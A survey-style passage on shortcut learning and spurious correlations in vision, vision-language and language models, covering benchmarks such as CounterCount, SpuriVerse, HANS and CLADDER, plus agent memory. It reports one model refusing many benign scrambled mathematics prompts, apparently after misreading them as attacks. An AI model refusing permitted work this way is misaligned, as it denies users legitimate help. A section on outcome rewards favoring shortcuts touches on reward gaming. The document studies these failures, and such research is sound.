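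For each kind, they compared CLIP's text labels with linear classifiers trained on its image vectors. They measured AUC, the probability that a true image of the class scores higher than a misleading one. The last column shows how much AUC rose when they used longer class descriptions and phrases such as "an image of a".

| Kind of failure | Cases | More robust method | AUC gain from fuller prompts |
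| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous words ("crane" as bird or machine) | 76 | Linear classifier | 0.151 |
| Compound nouns ("Egyptian cat") | 78 | Linear classifier | 0.055 |
| Text inside the image | 21 | Linear classifier | 0.117 |
| Spurious visual cues | 57 | CLIP's text labels | −0.005 |

About two thirds of the cases come from the wording of the label, so a better description can help, but it did not help with spurious visual cues. The comparison between methods is less conclusive, because Dreyer and colleagues found the first three kinds of cases by looking for mistakes made with text labels. Their test of visual cues included 50 spurious features that earlier researchers had found in ImageNet, which was used to train the linear classifiers. Each method may therefore look worse on the cases drawn from its own weaknesses.

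Reading text inside images helps CLIP match them to their captions. Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, found that about half of the images in LAION-2B contain text, and that about 30% of caption words also appear in the image. But reading the text becomes a shortcut when the task is to identify the object.

### What each kind of test can establish

Testing a model on photographs sorted by background measures its accuracy on real, unaltered images, but it can't isolate the background's effect because the animal's pose, coat and distance from the camera vary along with the background.

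Edited images can show whether CLIP relies on backgrounds. If changing only the background changes the model's answer, the background affected that answer. Graying out the background tests the model without that information, while replacing it also adds misleading evidence, such as a railway track. Both edits can produce images unlike any in the training data, which may cause some of the lost accuracy. Using the same editing tool to move the object to another background typical for it would help measure how much.

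Internal attribution can find features that nobody thought to test, but it doesn't show whether the model is wrong to use them. Its estimates are also approximate, and Dreyer and colleagues analyzed only the final layer. Editing the images can test what attribution suggests. They did this with a linear classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, built on a medical version of CLIP. Using attribution, they found a component for red coloring, which the classifier counted as evidence against melanoma. When they made the images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

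They then retrained the classifier on image vectors shifted by random amounts along the red direction, and the loss on melanomas fell from 20.6 to 5.1 points. (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) found in *SWORDBENCH* that removing a direction entirely can worsen results on images that lack the feature.) In the retrained classifier, the red component counted slightly toward melanoma instead. This makes medical sense only if the redness is in the lesion rather than the surrounding skin.

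## Do vision-language models answer from the image or from what is usual?

A vision-language model can answer a question about a picture correctly without using the relevant part of it. Almost every rabbit has two ears, so a model that recognizes a rabbit can answer "two" from what it learned in training. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 554 pairs of images. One image in each pair is normal, and the other shows an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. People got 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones right. Sixteen vision-language models averaged 91.6% on the normal images but 49.5% on the altered ones.

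When the task is to count ears, the kind of animal is a spurious feature.

### Counting the ears

An image generator produced each normal picture and then changed the number of one thing in it, such as a parrot's legs, with instructions to keep the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. The researchers checked every pair by hand. Each question had four options, which for a parrot with four legs were two (the usual number), three, four (the correct answer) and five.

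The models chose the usual number for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong number for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors were the usual number. That share would be about 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. It was still 74% when the models had to supply a number themselves.

Models gave the usual number most often for parts whose number varies least in real life. They gave it for 73% of the altered insects and other crawling creatures, but for only 9% of the altered buildings, which can have any number of chimneys. They also gave it far more often when the edit removed a part (64–67% of images) than when it added one (22–36%), possibly because a leg that doesn't show in an ordinary photograph is usually just hidden.

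Some errors are ordinary miscounts. Accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the picture showed two of the part being counted to 20% when it showed seven or more, which is why most of the counts are small.

The human score slightly overstates how well one unwarned person would do. It is a majority vote of 25 people per image, all of whom had passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered. They therefore knew to expect odd pictures, while the models in the main test were given no warning. But when Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were digitally altered, average accuracy rose only to 53.8%, so the missing warning explains little of the gap.

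The main runs also had reasoning turned off and left out the strongest models of 2026. Fourteen of the sixteen models were open-weight with at most 32 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal images (96.9%) but only 47.5% on altered ones, compared with 64.6% for the open-weight Gemma-4-31B. High accuracy on normal images is therefore weak evidence that a model counts.

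### What triggers the usual answer?

Alzahrani and colleagues tested whether changing the question, the image or the model's processing would reduce the bias. The table shows the average effect on altered images, in percentage points.

| Change | Models | Accuracy | Answers giving the usual number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic names in the question ("animal" for "parrot") | 16 | almost none | almost none |
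| Everything blurred except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| A warning that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Reasoning switched on | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| More attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

The results with generic names show that the question doesn't need to contain the word "parrot" to trigger the answer "two". They don't establish Alzahrani and colleagues' inference that the knowledge must come from the vision side of the model. The image encoder may recognize the parrot and the language model may then supply the number of legs, which would produce the same answers in this test. The blurring result fits either explanation, since blurring makes the animal harder to recognize while leaving its legs sharp.

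The attention experiment tests whether the model has the evidence but doesn't use it enough. When a model produces its answer, each of its attention heads gives every image patch j a weight

exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where zⱼ is a score the head computes. The weight determines how much that patch contributes to the head's output. In two models that the researchers examined, the counted parts received 35% and 20% more attention before correct answers than before wrong ones. The researchers then added log α to the scores of those patches, with α set to 2 or 3, which multiplies exp(zⱼ) by α. If the patches had 10% of a head's attention, α = 3 would raise their share to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. In some settings they also blocked the rest of the image.

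Accuracy rose in all 14 open-weight models, by 0.9 to 5.8 points. This is some evidence that the models had information they weren't using, because the change adds nothing to the image. But the researchers tried 12 settings per model and used the same images to pick the best one and to report its accuracy, which would produce a small gain even if the method did nothing. They call the result an upper bound.

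No single change recovered more than about a tenth of the 42-point gap between normal and altered images. So these experiments identify several things that contribute to the bias, but most of it remains unexplained. The reasoning result is the least certain, because it comes from one run each of four open-weight models, two of them small. It may not hold for the strongest models, which are trained to reason at much greater length.

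### Logos, flags and chessboards

*CounterCount* refines an earlier test from *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered images of well-known things, including animals, logos, flags and game boards, and asked five leading models of the time to count the changed element. The models first answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered versions, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and it was 1% for birds with a third leg. Of all their answers about the altered versions, 75.7% matched the wrong answer the researchers had predicted.

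These scores are lower than those in *CounterCount*, even though the models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which reason before they answer. This may be partly because some of the questions require careful vision regardless of what is usual, such as counting the rows of a Go board with one row missing. Alzahrani and colleagues criticize the earlier test for mixing such large counts with small ones.

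Vo and colleagues also found evidence that context triggers the usual answer. Accuracy rose by 21 points when they masked the background of the altered images, and fell by 2 to 6 points when they added the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas" beside a logo with four stripes. In another task, models often missed the one odd cell in a grid and gave the answer that fit the surrounding pattern. The researchers had invented these grids, so the models can't have learned that answer in training and evidently inferred it from the rest of the picture.

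Accuracy rose to about 40% as the models reasoned for longer, then declined. Vo and colleagues describe the decline as overthinking, but the models may simply reason longest about the questions that are hardest for them.

*Seeing is Believing* (2026) extends the approach beyond counting. Its questions ask about an odd element of the image without hinting that anything is odd. All three wrong options are things that common sense would suggest, so a model can't find the answer by elimination. But this design also makes a wrong choice weaker evidence of bias than in *CounterCount*, where two of the options are neither usual nor right.

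### Correlations found in a model's mistakes

All these researchers decided beforehand which expectation to violate. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, instead started from mistakes that a model had already made, and built a set of 124 spurious correlations in five steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks. It got 11,225 wrong.
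2. GPT-4o examined its own errors and proposed spurious features that might have caused them, which left 1,717 candidates. Human reviewers accepted 194.
3. For each of these, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of scenes with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without. If an umbrella had made the model answer that the weather was rainy, both scenes would be sunny, but only one would contain an umbrella.
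4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description.
5. The researchers kept a case if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate on the pictures with the misleading feature. This left 124.

The fifth step makes this more than a collection of hard questions, but a correlation can pass it by chance. With ten pictures in each group, a 30-point gap is a difference of three pictures. A model with a 50% chance of being right on each picture would show a gap at least that large in the expected direction about 13% of the time. If three such models made independent errors, at least one would show it about 35% of the time. Some of the 124 correlations may therefore be noise. Others look more like plain misperception, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person.

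Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the 124 original questions, on the generated pictures with the misleading feature, and on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. All 15 models scored between 15.3% and 37.9% on the original questions, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing, although they got 64% to 85% of the ordinary questions right.

The way the questions were chosen exaggerates this result, most of all for GPT-4o. Every original question was included because GPT-4o once got it wrong. GPT-4o tied for last place on these questions, with 15.3%, but came third on the generated pictures, with 47.0%. Its low score on the original questions is mostly due to this selection. Other models were not directly selected against, so their below-chance scores suggest that many models tend to give the same wrong answers. But questions that one model got wrong are also more likely to be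 unusually hard or badly labeled, and human review may not remove all of these. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GPT-4o probably limited them to correlations close to its training data.

The same selection makes the tests of prompting harder to interpret. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 25.0%, and asking it to list possible spurious features and avoid using them raised it to 41.9%. Any change of prompt might have helped a little, since the questions were chosen because the plain prompt led to wrong answers. This concern doesn't apply to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which gained nothing from step-by-step reasoning but rose from 37.9% to 51.6% with the instruction about spurious features.

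### Training on misleading images

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on about 70% of the correlations and tested them on original questions from the 20% they held out. They averaged each figure over five random splits.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama-3.2-11B, unseen correlations | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen correlations | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
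| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original misleading images | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary images | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Generated misleading and ordinary images | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on generated misleading images raised Qwen's accuracy on correlations it had not been trained on from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. Llama's accuracy on ordinary questions fell by almost 17 points. Adding ordinary images to the training data recovered about half of the loss in both models.

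Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of not being distracted by a dominant feature, and that some of their accuracy on ordinary images had depended on shortcuts. But in every misleading training image, the most prominent object suggests the wrong answer, so a model could instead learn a new shortcut, which is to reject whatever that object suggests. It would succeed on unseen misleading images and fail on ordinary ones, where the obvious answer is usually right. Both explanations fit the table. Testing the models on pictures that contain the umbrella and do show rain would help to distinguish them, because a model that had learned to look at the weather would still get those right.

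### Missed objects and imagined ones

A model that relies on which objects usually appear together may miss an object in an unusual place, or report an absent object because the things usually found with it are present. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors with real photographs.

For each target object, GPT-4 listed up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then scored every photograph for each of these cues. The researchers separated the photographs that contained the target from those that didn't. From each group, they took the 50 or 100 photographs with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest, and asked each model in three wordings whether the target was present. The table shows how often the models answered yes on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

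| Model | Object present, cue present | Object present, cue absent | Object absent, cue present | Object absent, cue absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The models missed between 14% and 32% of the objects shown without the cue. When the cue was present but the object was not, they reported the object at least four times as often as when both were missing. In one case, LLaVA reported birds in pictures of empty bird feeders.

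Hosseini and colleagues kept only the cue with the largest effect for each object, so these figures overstate the effect of a typical cue. As in CounterAnimal, the photographs also differ in other ways. For example, a hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or partly hidden. A street scene is also more likely than a kitchen to contain a hydrant that COCO's annotators overlooked, so some of the "imagined" objects may be real. The researchers dropped three kinds of object that were often overlooked.

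A more controlled experiment used the same photographs but deleted the patches covering the object before the image encoder processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of the COCO pictures with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. The difference is evidence that the model relies on the cue. The high rate without the cue is harder to interpret, because an image with a hole in the shape of the object is unlike anything in the training data, and the outline may reveal what was deleted.

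Hosseini and colleagues tried five changes to the prompt, and none closed the gap. Some mainly made the model more reluctant to say yes. When they had Qwen2-VL describe the picture before answering, the rate of false reports when the cue was present fell from 9.5% to 4.0%, but the share of real objects it recognized when the cue was absent also fell, from 91.9% to 82.3%.

Part of the problem seems to arise in the image encoder. The researchers trained linear probes on the encoder's vectors alone and found an average gap of about 6 points between photographs with and without the cue, close to the gap for the full Qwen2-VL on the same dataset. A probe can learn the cue from its own training photographs, so this doesn't prove that the encoder causes the full model's errors. But it suggests that better prompts or a better language model wouldn't be enough to fix them.

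### How much does this matter for the best models?

Most of the models in these experiments were small or are now old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, some with images and some without. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text questions.

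These models are therefore usually, but not reliably, right about simple pictures. The 86% is probably lower than it would be for simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five slightly older models had failed at least once in four attempts.

In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) report much lower scores on 2,876 visual questions. Three people had to solve each question independently, and the researchers removed any that could be answered from the text alone, a shortcut that also affects the multimodal reward models discussed later. The best of the eight models, GPT-6 Astra, got only 65.6% right, even though it needed just one correct answer in three tries at each question. No model scored above 27.5% on counting.

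But the researchers had also removed the questions that current models already answered reliably, which lowers the scores. Some questions also require counting far more than a rabbit's four ears, including one that requires finding 106 rings of the same color. On other visual tasks, the best models now beat people. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about the relative positions of objects, against 87.2% for people, although the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions.

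Of these tests, *CounterCount* comes closest to showing that a model relied on what is usual. The two images in each pair differ in one count, and miscounting alone would rarely produce the usual number as the wrong answer. *SpuriVerse*, which uses generated pictures, and *SpurLens*, which uses photographs, give weaker evidence. Both compare images with and without a suspected feature, but other things in the images change too. *Humanity's First Exam* and *HumanSightBench* cannot show that a model relied on what is usual, because it may also err on either by misperceiving the image, misreading the question or reasoning badly. Su and colleagues say that their test does not isolate the cause.

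In one example from *HumanSightBench*, models do seem to rely on the usual answer. A speech bubble in a comic contains the misspelled word "cirto", which GPT-6 Astra and three other models each read as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three tries. CLIP's text-in-image errors are different, because CLIP reads the word correctly but gets the object wrong. Su and colleagues don't know how common such substitutions are. To find out, one could put correctly spelled words, misspelled words and meaningless strings of the same length into the same bubble. If a model read the meaningless strings correctly but still corrected the misspelled words, trouble making out the letters could not explain its errors.

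## Which surface cues do language models rely on?

Text has spurious features too, such as the number of words two sentences share. The classic example is from natural-language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. "The actor was paid by the judge" contains every word of "The actor paid the judge" but doesn't entail it. A model that judges entailment by word overlap would wrongly predict entailment here.

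McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to detect this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the test's 30,000 sentence pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a leading language model of the time, on a standard NLI dataset called MNLI. BERT got almost every pair right when the shortcut worked, but scored far below chance when it didn't, with 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object.

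MNLI's training set contained little evidence against the word-overlap shortcut, with 2,158 pairs that fit it and 261 counterexamples. In 133 of the counterexamples, only the premise contained a negation (for example, "I don't care" paired with "I care"), so a model could get them right with a second shortcut that treats such a negation as a sign of contradiction. BERT had the grammatical knowledge it needed, since the same version did well on tests that require telling a verb's subject from its object.

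Small recent models still learn shortcuts from fine-tuning data, but how much they rely on them depends on the cue. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, which have about a billion parameters each, to classify sentences as positive or negative. When 99% of the 2,000 training sentences were in capitals if negative and lowercase if positive, Llama's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, about chance. With 10,000 training sentences and the same 99%, Llama reached 69.6%, but Gemma hardly improved, from 60.2% to 61.2%.

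A prefix naming one speaker for positive sentences and another for negative ones did less harm. Gemma still got 84.2% of ordinary sentences right, even though a linear probe could easily read the prefix from its internal vectors. Singh proposes that a shortcut does harm when the probe's direction for it lines up with the direction for the task. But Llama was 30 points less accurate without the prefixes, even though the overlap between the two directions stayed low.

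### Sentence patterns that stand for a subject

A model can also associate a grammatical pattern with a subject area. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are part-of-speech sequences that recur often in a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If geography questions use this template much more often than other questions, a model may learn to answer with a country whenever a question has this template.

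To test this, they built a training set of 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts, such as the pair Paris and France. They grouped the facts into domains by type of relation, such as a place's country or a work's genre, and gave each domain its own template. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, and tested it on five variants of each prompt. The table shows an example of each variant and the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Instruct model.

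| Variant | Example | Template from the same domain | Template from another domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent (random words, same parts of speech) | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase (same meaning, new template) | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

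Accuracy on exact prompts fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the template came from another domain. It fell by 0.51 for the 1-billion-parameter model and by 0.41 for the 7-billion-parameter model, so using a larger model did not prevent the drop. Replacing key words with their antonyms had little effect as long as the template came from the right domain.

The experiment's design makes these results look worse than they are. Shaib and colleagues kept the wording of the training sentences vague so that it would not reveal the domain. One template states that the subject "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the answer. If the subject is Paris, the answer could be France, Europe or the Seine, and the template is the only clue to which one counts as correct in the training data. The experiment shows that models can learn to use templates this way, but not that they would rely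 on them over the meaning of a clearly worded question.

The low score on disfluent prompts is also evidence that the models don't respond to parts of speech alone. These prompts keep the template but replace its words with random ones, and the 13B model got only 13% of them right. It evidently needed some familiar wording as well.

Testing a model someone else trained is harder, because the researcher doesn't know which templates went with which domains. Shaib and colleagues used templates from FlanV2, a collection of fine-tuning instructions, and combined every input with every template for its task. If the model answered an input correctly with a given template, they counted that template as in-domain for the input. If not, they counted it as cross-domain. They then tested the other four variants. A model that relies on the template should do well in-domain, even on prompts with broken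 meaning, and much worse cross-domain.

The results were mixed. In tweet sentiment classification, accuracy on synonym prompts fell from 0.85 in-domain to 0.48 cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o, but stayed at 0.33 for Llama-4-Maverick. Llama's accuracy on antonym prompts fell from 0.67 to 0.22. On an NLI task, Llama's accuracy hardly changed with any variant, which Shaib and colleagues interpret as memorization. OLMo-2's accuracy on disfluent tweet prompts was only 0.15 even in-domain, which doesn't fit the expected pattern.

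The method itself also causes some of the drop. Synonym prompts closely resemble the exact ones, so a model will tend to do better on variants of templates it handled correctly than on variants of those it failed, whatever the reason for the failure. Of these models, only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on the two datasets, and the study did not include reasoning models. Shaib and colleagues also report that reliance on templates can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

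### Finding shortcuts automatically

HANS and the template experiments required someone to suspect a particular cue first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Running these programs on the labeled data shows which patterns occur with a label more often than chance would explain, and each one must then be confirmed on a second portion of the data.

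The next step tests whether a trained model uses the pattern. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. For instance, it might change "she has never been to Paris" to "she has yet to visit Paris" to remove the word "never". The program checks that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks that the right label is unchanged. The measured effect is

Δp = average of [ p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text) ]

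where p is the probability the classifier gives to the label that the pattern suggests. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers this probability by more than 0.03 on average and the change is statistically significant.

On MNLI, the method found ten patterns, including negation in the hypothesis and three kinds of word overlap. BERT used nine of them, while RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, used six. Neither model used the pattern in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", even though it multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten. Counting correlations in the dataset would have wrongly flagged this pattern as a cue the models use.

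Movie reviews served as a control. Words of praise or criticism correlate strongly with the label because they express the sentiment that the task measures. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 such patterns and found that BERT exploited none of them, though they used only one training run for each dataset.

They then used the confirmed patterns to form groups for retraining, without human labels. On HANS, where always answering "entailment" would score 50%, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, with considerable variation between runs. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained four points. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity, six of the ten patterns involved names of demographic groups. Retraining BERT's last layer with the pattern-based groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as an earlier result with hand-labeled groups (70.1%).

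The search can only find cues that a short program can detect, which excludes most shortcuts based on topic or style. The edits are also imperfect. Of 100 checked, 94 preserved the correct label. When a text contained several patterns, the edit usually removed them together, so the measured effect can overstate each pattern's contribution.

### Do rewards for correct answers favor shortcuts?

The models discussed so far mostly learned from labeled examples. Reasoning models also learn by reinforcement learning: the model writes out a solution and receives a reward, often only if the final answer is correct. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such outcome rewards can favor shortcuts, and that process supervision, which rewards each correct step, discourages them.

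Let C be the core feature (the logic of the problem), S a shortcut feature, and R the reward. The argument has two main assumptions:

- On the training problems, R is independent of C given S. In other words, once a model uses the shortcut, following the logic earns it nothing more.
- Learning S takes far fewer examples than learning C.

A model can therefore get the full reward with an internal representation that contains no information about C beyond what S provides. If the shortcut works on a share η of new problems and the model's average loss on the rest is at least δ, its expected loss is at least (1 − η)δ. More training problems of the same kind don't reduce this bound, because they leave η unchanged.

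The argument depends mostly on the first assumption, which is plausible for yes-or-no questions built from a few patterns. It is much less plausible for varied mathematics problems, where it is hard to think of a surface feature that predicts a long numerical answer as well as solving the problem does. If the shortcut sometimes fails in training, using the logic earns extra reward. Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the core feature in this situation. The theorem proves only that a shortcut solution exists. The claim that training will find it is inferred from the second assumption, and no part of the derivation is specific to reinforcement learning.

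Chen and colleagues tested the idea on 472 competition mathematics problems, each with a second version in which the prompt changed a rule. For example, if addition comes before multiplication, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14.

| Model | Reward for | Standard rules | Changed rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Final answer | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Each step | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Final answer | 79.2% | 43.6% |
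| Qwen2.5-7B | Each step | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Final answer | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Each step | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Process supervision made a large difference under the changed rules and almost none under the standard ones. Models trained on final answers often restated the new rule and then calculated by the old one. Linear probes found little information about the changed operations in these models, but did find it in the deeper layers of models trained on intermediate steps.

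This is good evidence that process supervision helped these models follow unfamiliar rules, but weaker evidence that outcome rewards taught them a shortcut. The supposed shortcut is the ordinary order of operations, which the models knew from pretraining and which is correct for ordinary problems. The comparison also lacks scores from before either kind of training, so the models may have been no better at following new rules before they were trained with outcome rewards. The largest model had 8 billion parameters.

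### Reworded mathematics problems

If training on final answers commonly produced shortcuts, the strongest reasoning models should fail when familiar problems appear in an unfamiliar form. Earlier models often failed this way. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 test, generates new versions of grade-school word problems from templates. Adding one clause that only seemed relevant lowered accuracy by up to 65%, according to a summary in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026).

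Changing the names and numbers in math word problems now hurts models' performance less than it used to. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a recent model did the arithmetic reliably when it reasoned step by step. Having the model write a program to solve the problem was the least robust method. If the model misreads the problem, its program will correctly solve the wrong problem, whereas a model that reasons in writing may still correct its mistake.

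The best models also handle much stranger changes. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. Some inserted "not not" before adjectives, some reversed the order of the words, and others wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. The mathematics stayed the same, and the prompt explained how to recover the original text for all but the "not not" changes. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for the open-weight Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model refused to process many of the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified them as attacks.

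The study concludes that the open-weight models' reasoning is overfit to standard formatting. But all the models handled changes of wording fairly well, and the open-weight ones failed mostly when they had to reassemble text from single characters. Language models process text in chunks of several characters, so these tasks are hard for them whether or not they rely on a shortcut. The study also marked answers wrong if they exceeded a length limit, and unscrambling a problem uses up part of that limit.

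*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists olympiad problems on which frontier models still lose accuracy when the problems are altered. Its alterations include rewording, irrelevant information and typos. The list contains selected examples, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

### Causal questions from a generator

A test generator can avoid repeating training questions and still reproduce the same shortcuts. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) examined CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes which variables influence which, gives some probabilities, and asks, for instance, whether a treatment raises the chance of recovery. GPT-5.5 with reasoning answers 94.7% correctly.

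A random forest, a simple classifier built from decision trees, answered 87% of CLADDER questions correctly using features such as the length of the question, the first two probabilities and the presence of words like "increase". Many questions about a treatment's effect can be answered by comparing two of the stated probabilities. In another type, the answer depends only on whether the question asks if one thing affects another or if it does *not*. Four open-weight models that scored between 52% and 64% all exceeded 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples. CLADDER data has been public since 2023, so newer models may well have trained on it.

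Clarke and colleagues then deleted information from the questions. Removing the background and the description of what influences what lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Even when they removed probabilities needed for the calculation, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance. By contrast, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about zero across 100 tries.

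These results show that a high CLADDER score is poor evidence of causal reasoning. They don't establish the explanation favored in the paper, that the models learned the generator's patterns from its published data. Comparing two probabilities is often the correct method when nothing else influences both treatment and outcome, and a model may assume there is no such influence unless told otherwise. Turning on reasoning also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 76.3% to 91.7%, a larger gain than would be expected if the model were only recognizing familiar patterns.

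Results on a second benchmark, CounterBench, are harder to interpret. Every commercial model tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that success on CLADDER doesn't generalize. But the random forest trained on CLADDER scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so the commercial models can't be relying on the same cues as the random forest. It is also odd that several generations of models all scored at chance, possibly because the benchmark's answers follow conventions that the prompt doesn't explain. Comparing those answers with human experts' answers would help settle this.

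### Shortcuts in an agent's memory

An AI agent can encounter new spurious correlations after training, because many agents store records of past tasks and retrieve those that resemble the current one. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of a household agent. When its task is to heat food, the agent retrieves records that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave is also the right action. The agent may then go to the microwave whenever a retrieved record mentions one, even if the current task is to cool a tomato.

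In this example, the type of task is a confounder. The paper also covers confounders that nobody recorded, such as a user's unstated preference, and correlations that arise from the choice of which events to store. It tests four memory systems with queries designed to trigger each kind of spurious correlation. On household tasks, adding the AriGraph memory system to Qwen3.6-27B raised accuracy on ordinary queries from 51.9% to 86.2%. But the share of responses that followed a spurious pattern also rose, from 7–16% to 46–77%, depending on the kind of correlation.

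Part of this increase is unavoidable because an agent without a memory has no misleading records to follow. The queries also target this weakness, so the rates don't measure how often it matters in ordinary use. The finding that accuracy and spurious reasoning rise together is still plausible, because the same similarity search retrieves both useful and misleading records.

Each record in the agent's memory has a vector h, and the vectors of records written in the same situation share a component that reflects the situation more than the records' content. The paper's remedy, CAMEL, estimates this component as the average μ of those vectors and stores h − μ instead of h. When the agent searches its memory, CAMEL ranks records lower if their scores depend heavily on directions that mainly distinguish situations.

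With Llama-4 and a memory system called G-Memory, CAMEL raised accuracy on ordinary household tasks from 83.4% to 91.0%. Spurious responses fell from 41.9% to 22.9% for recorded confounders and from 57.6% to 38.3% for unrecorded ones. Subtracting the average could discard useful information, since the situation an event happened in is sometimes what makes its record relevant.

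## Do models learn the rule behind the data or separate rules of thumb?

Two models can make the same accurate predictions using different rules. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, which can also be used to calculate things that Kepler's description doesn't cover, such as the force on a planet. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model trained to predict orbits learns Newton's law. They concluded that it instead learns narrow rules of thumb that fail on new tasks.

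### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues call the underlying rule a world model, which they define as a set of states and a function φ that assigns a state to each input. In a board game, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the resulting board. A model's inductive bias is the kind of function, such as a simple one, that it tends to learn when several fit the data. The inductive bias probe tests whether a pretrained model tends to learn functions of the state.

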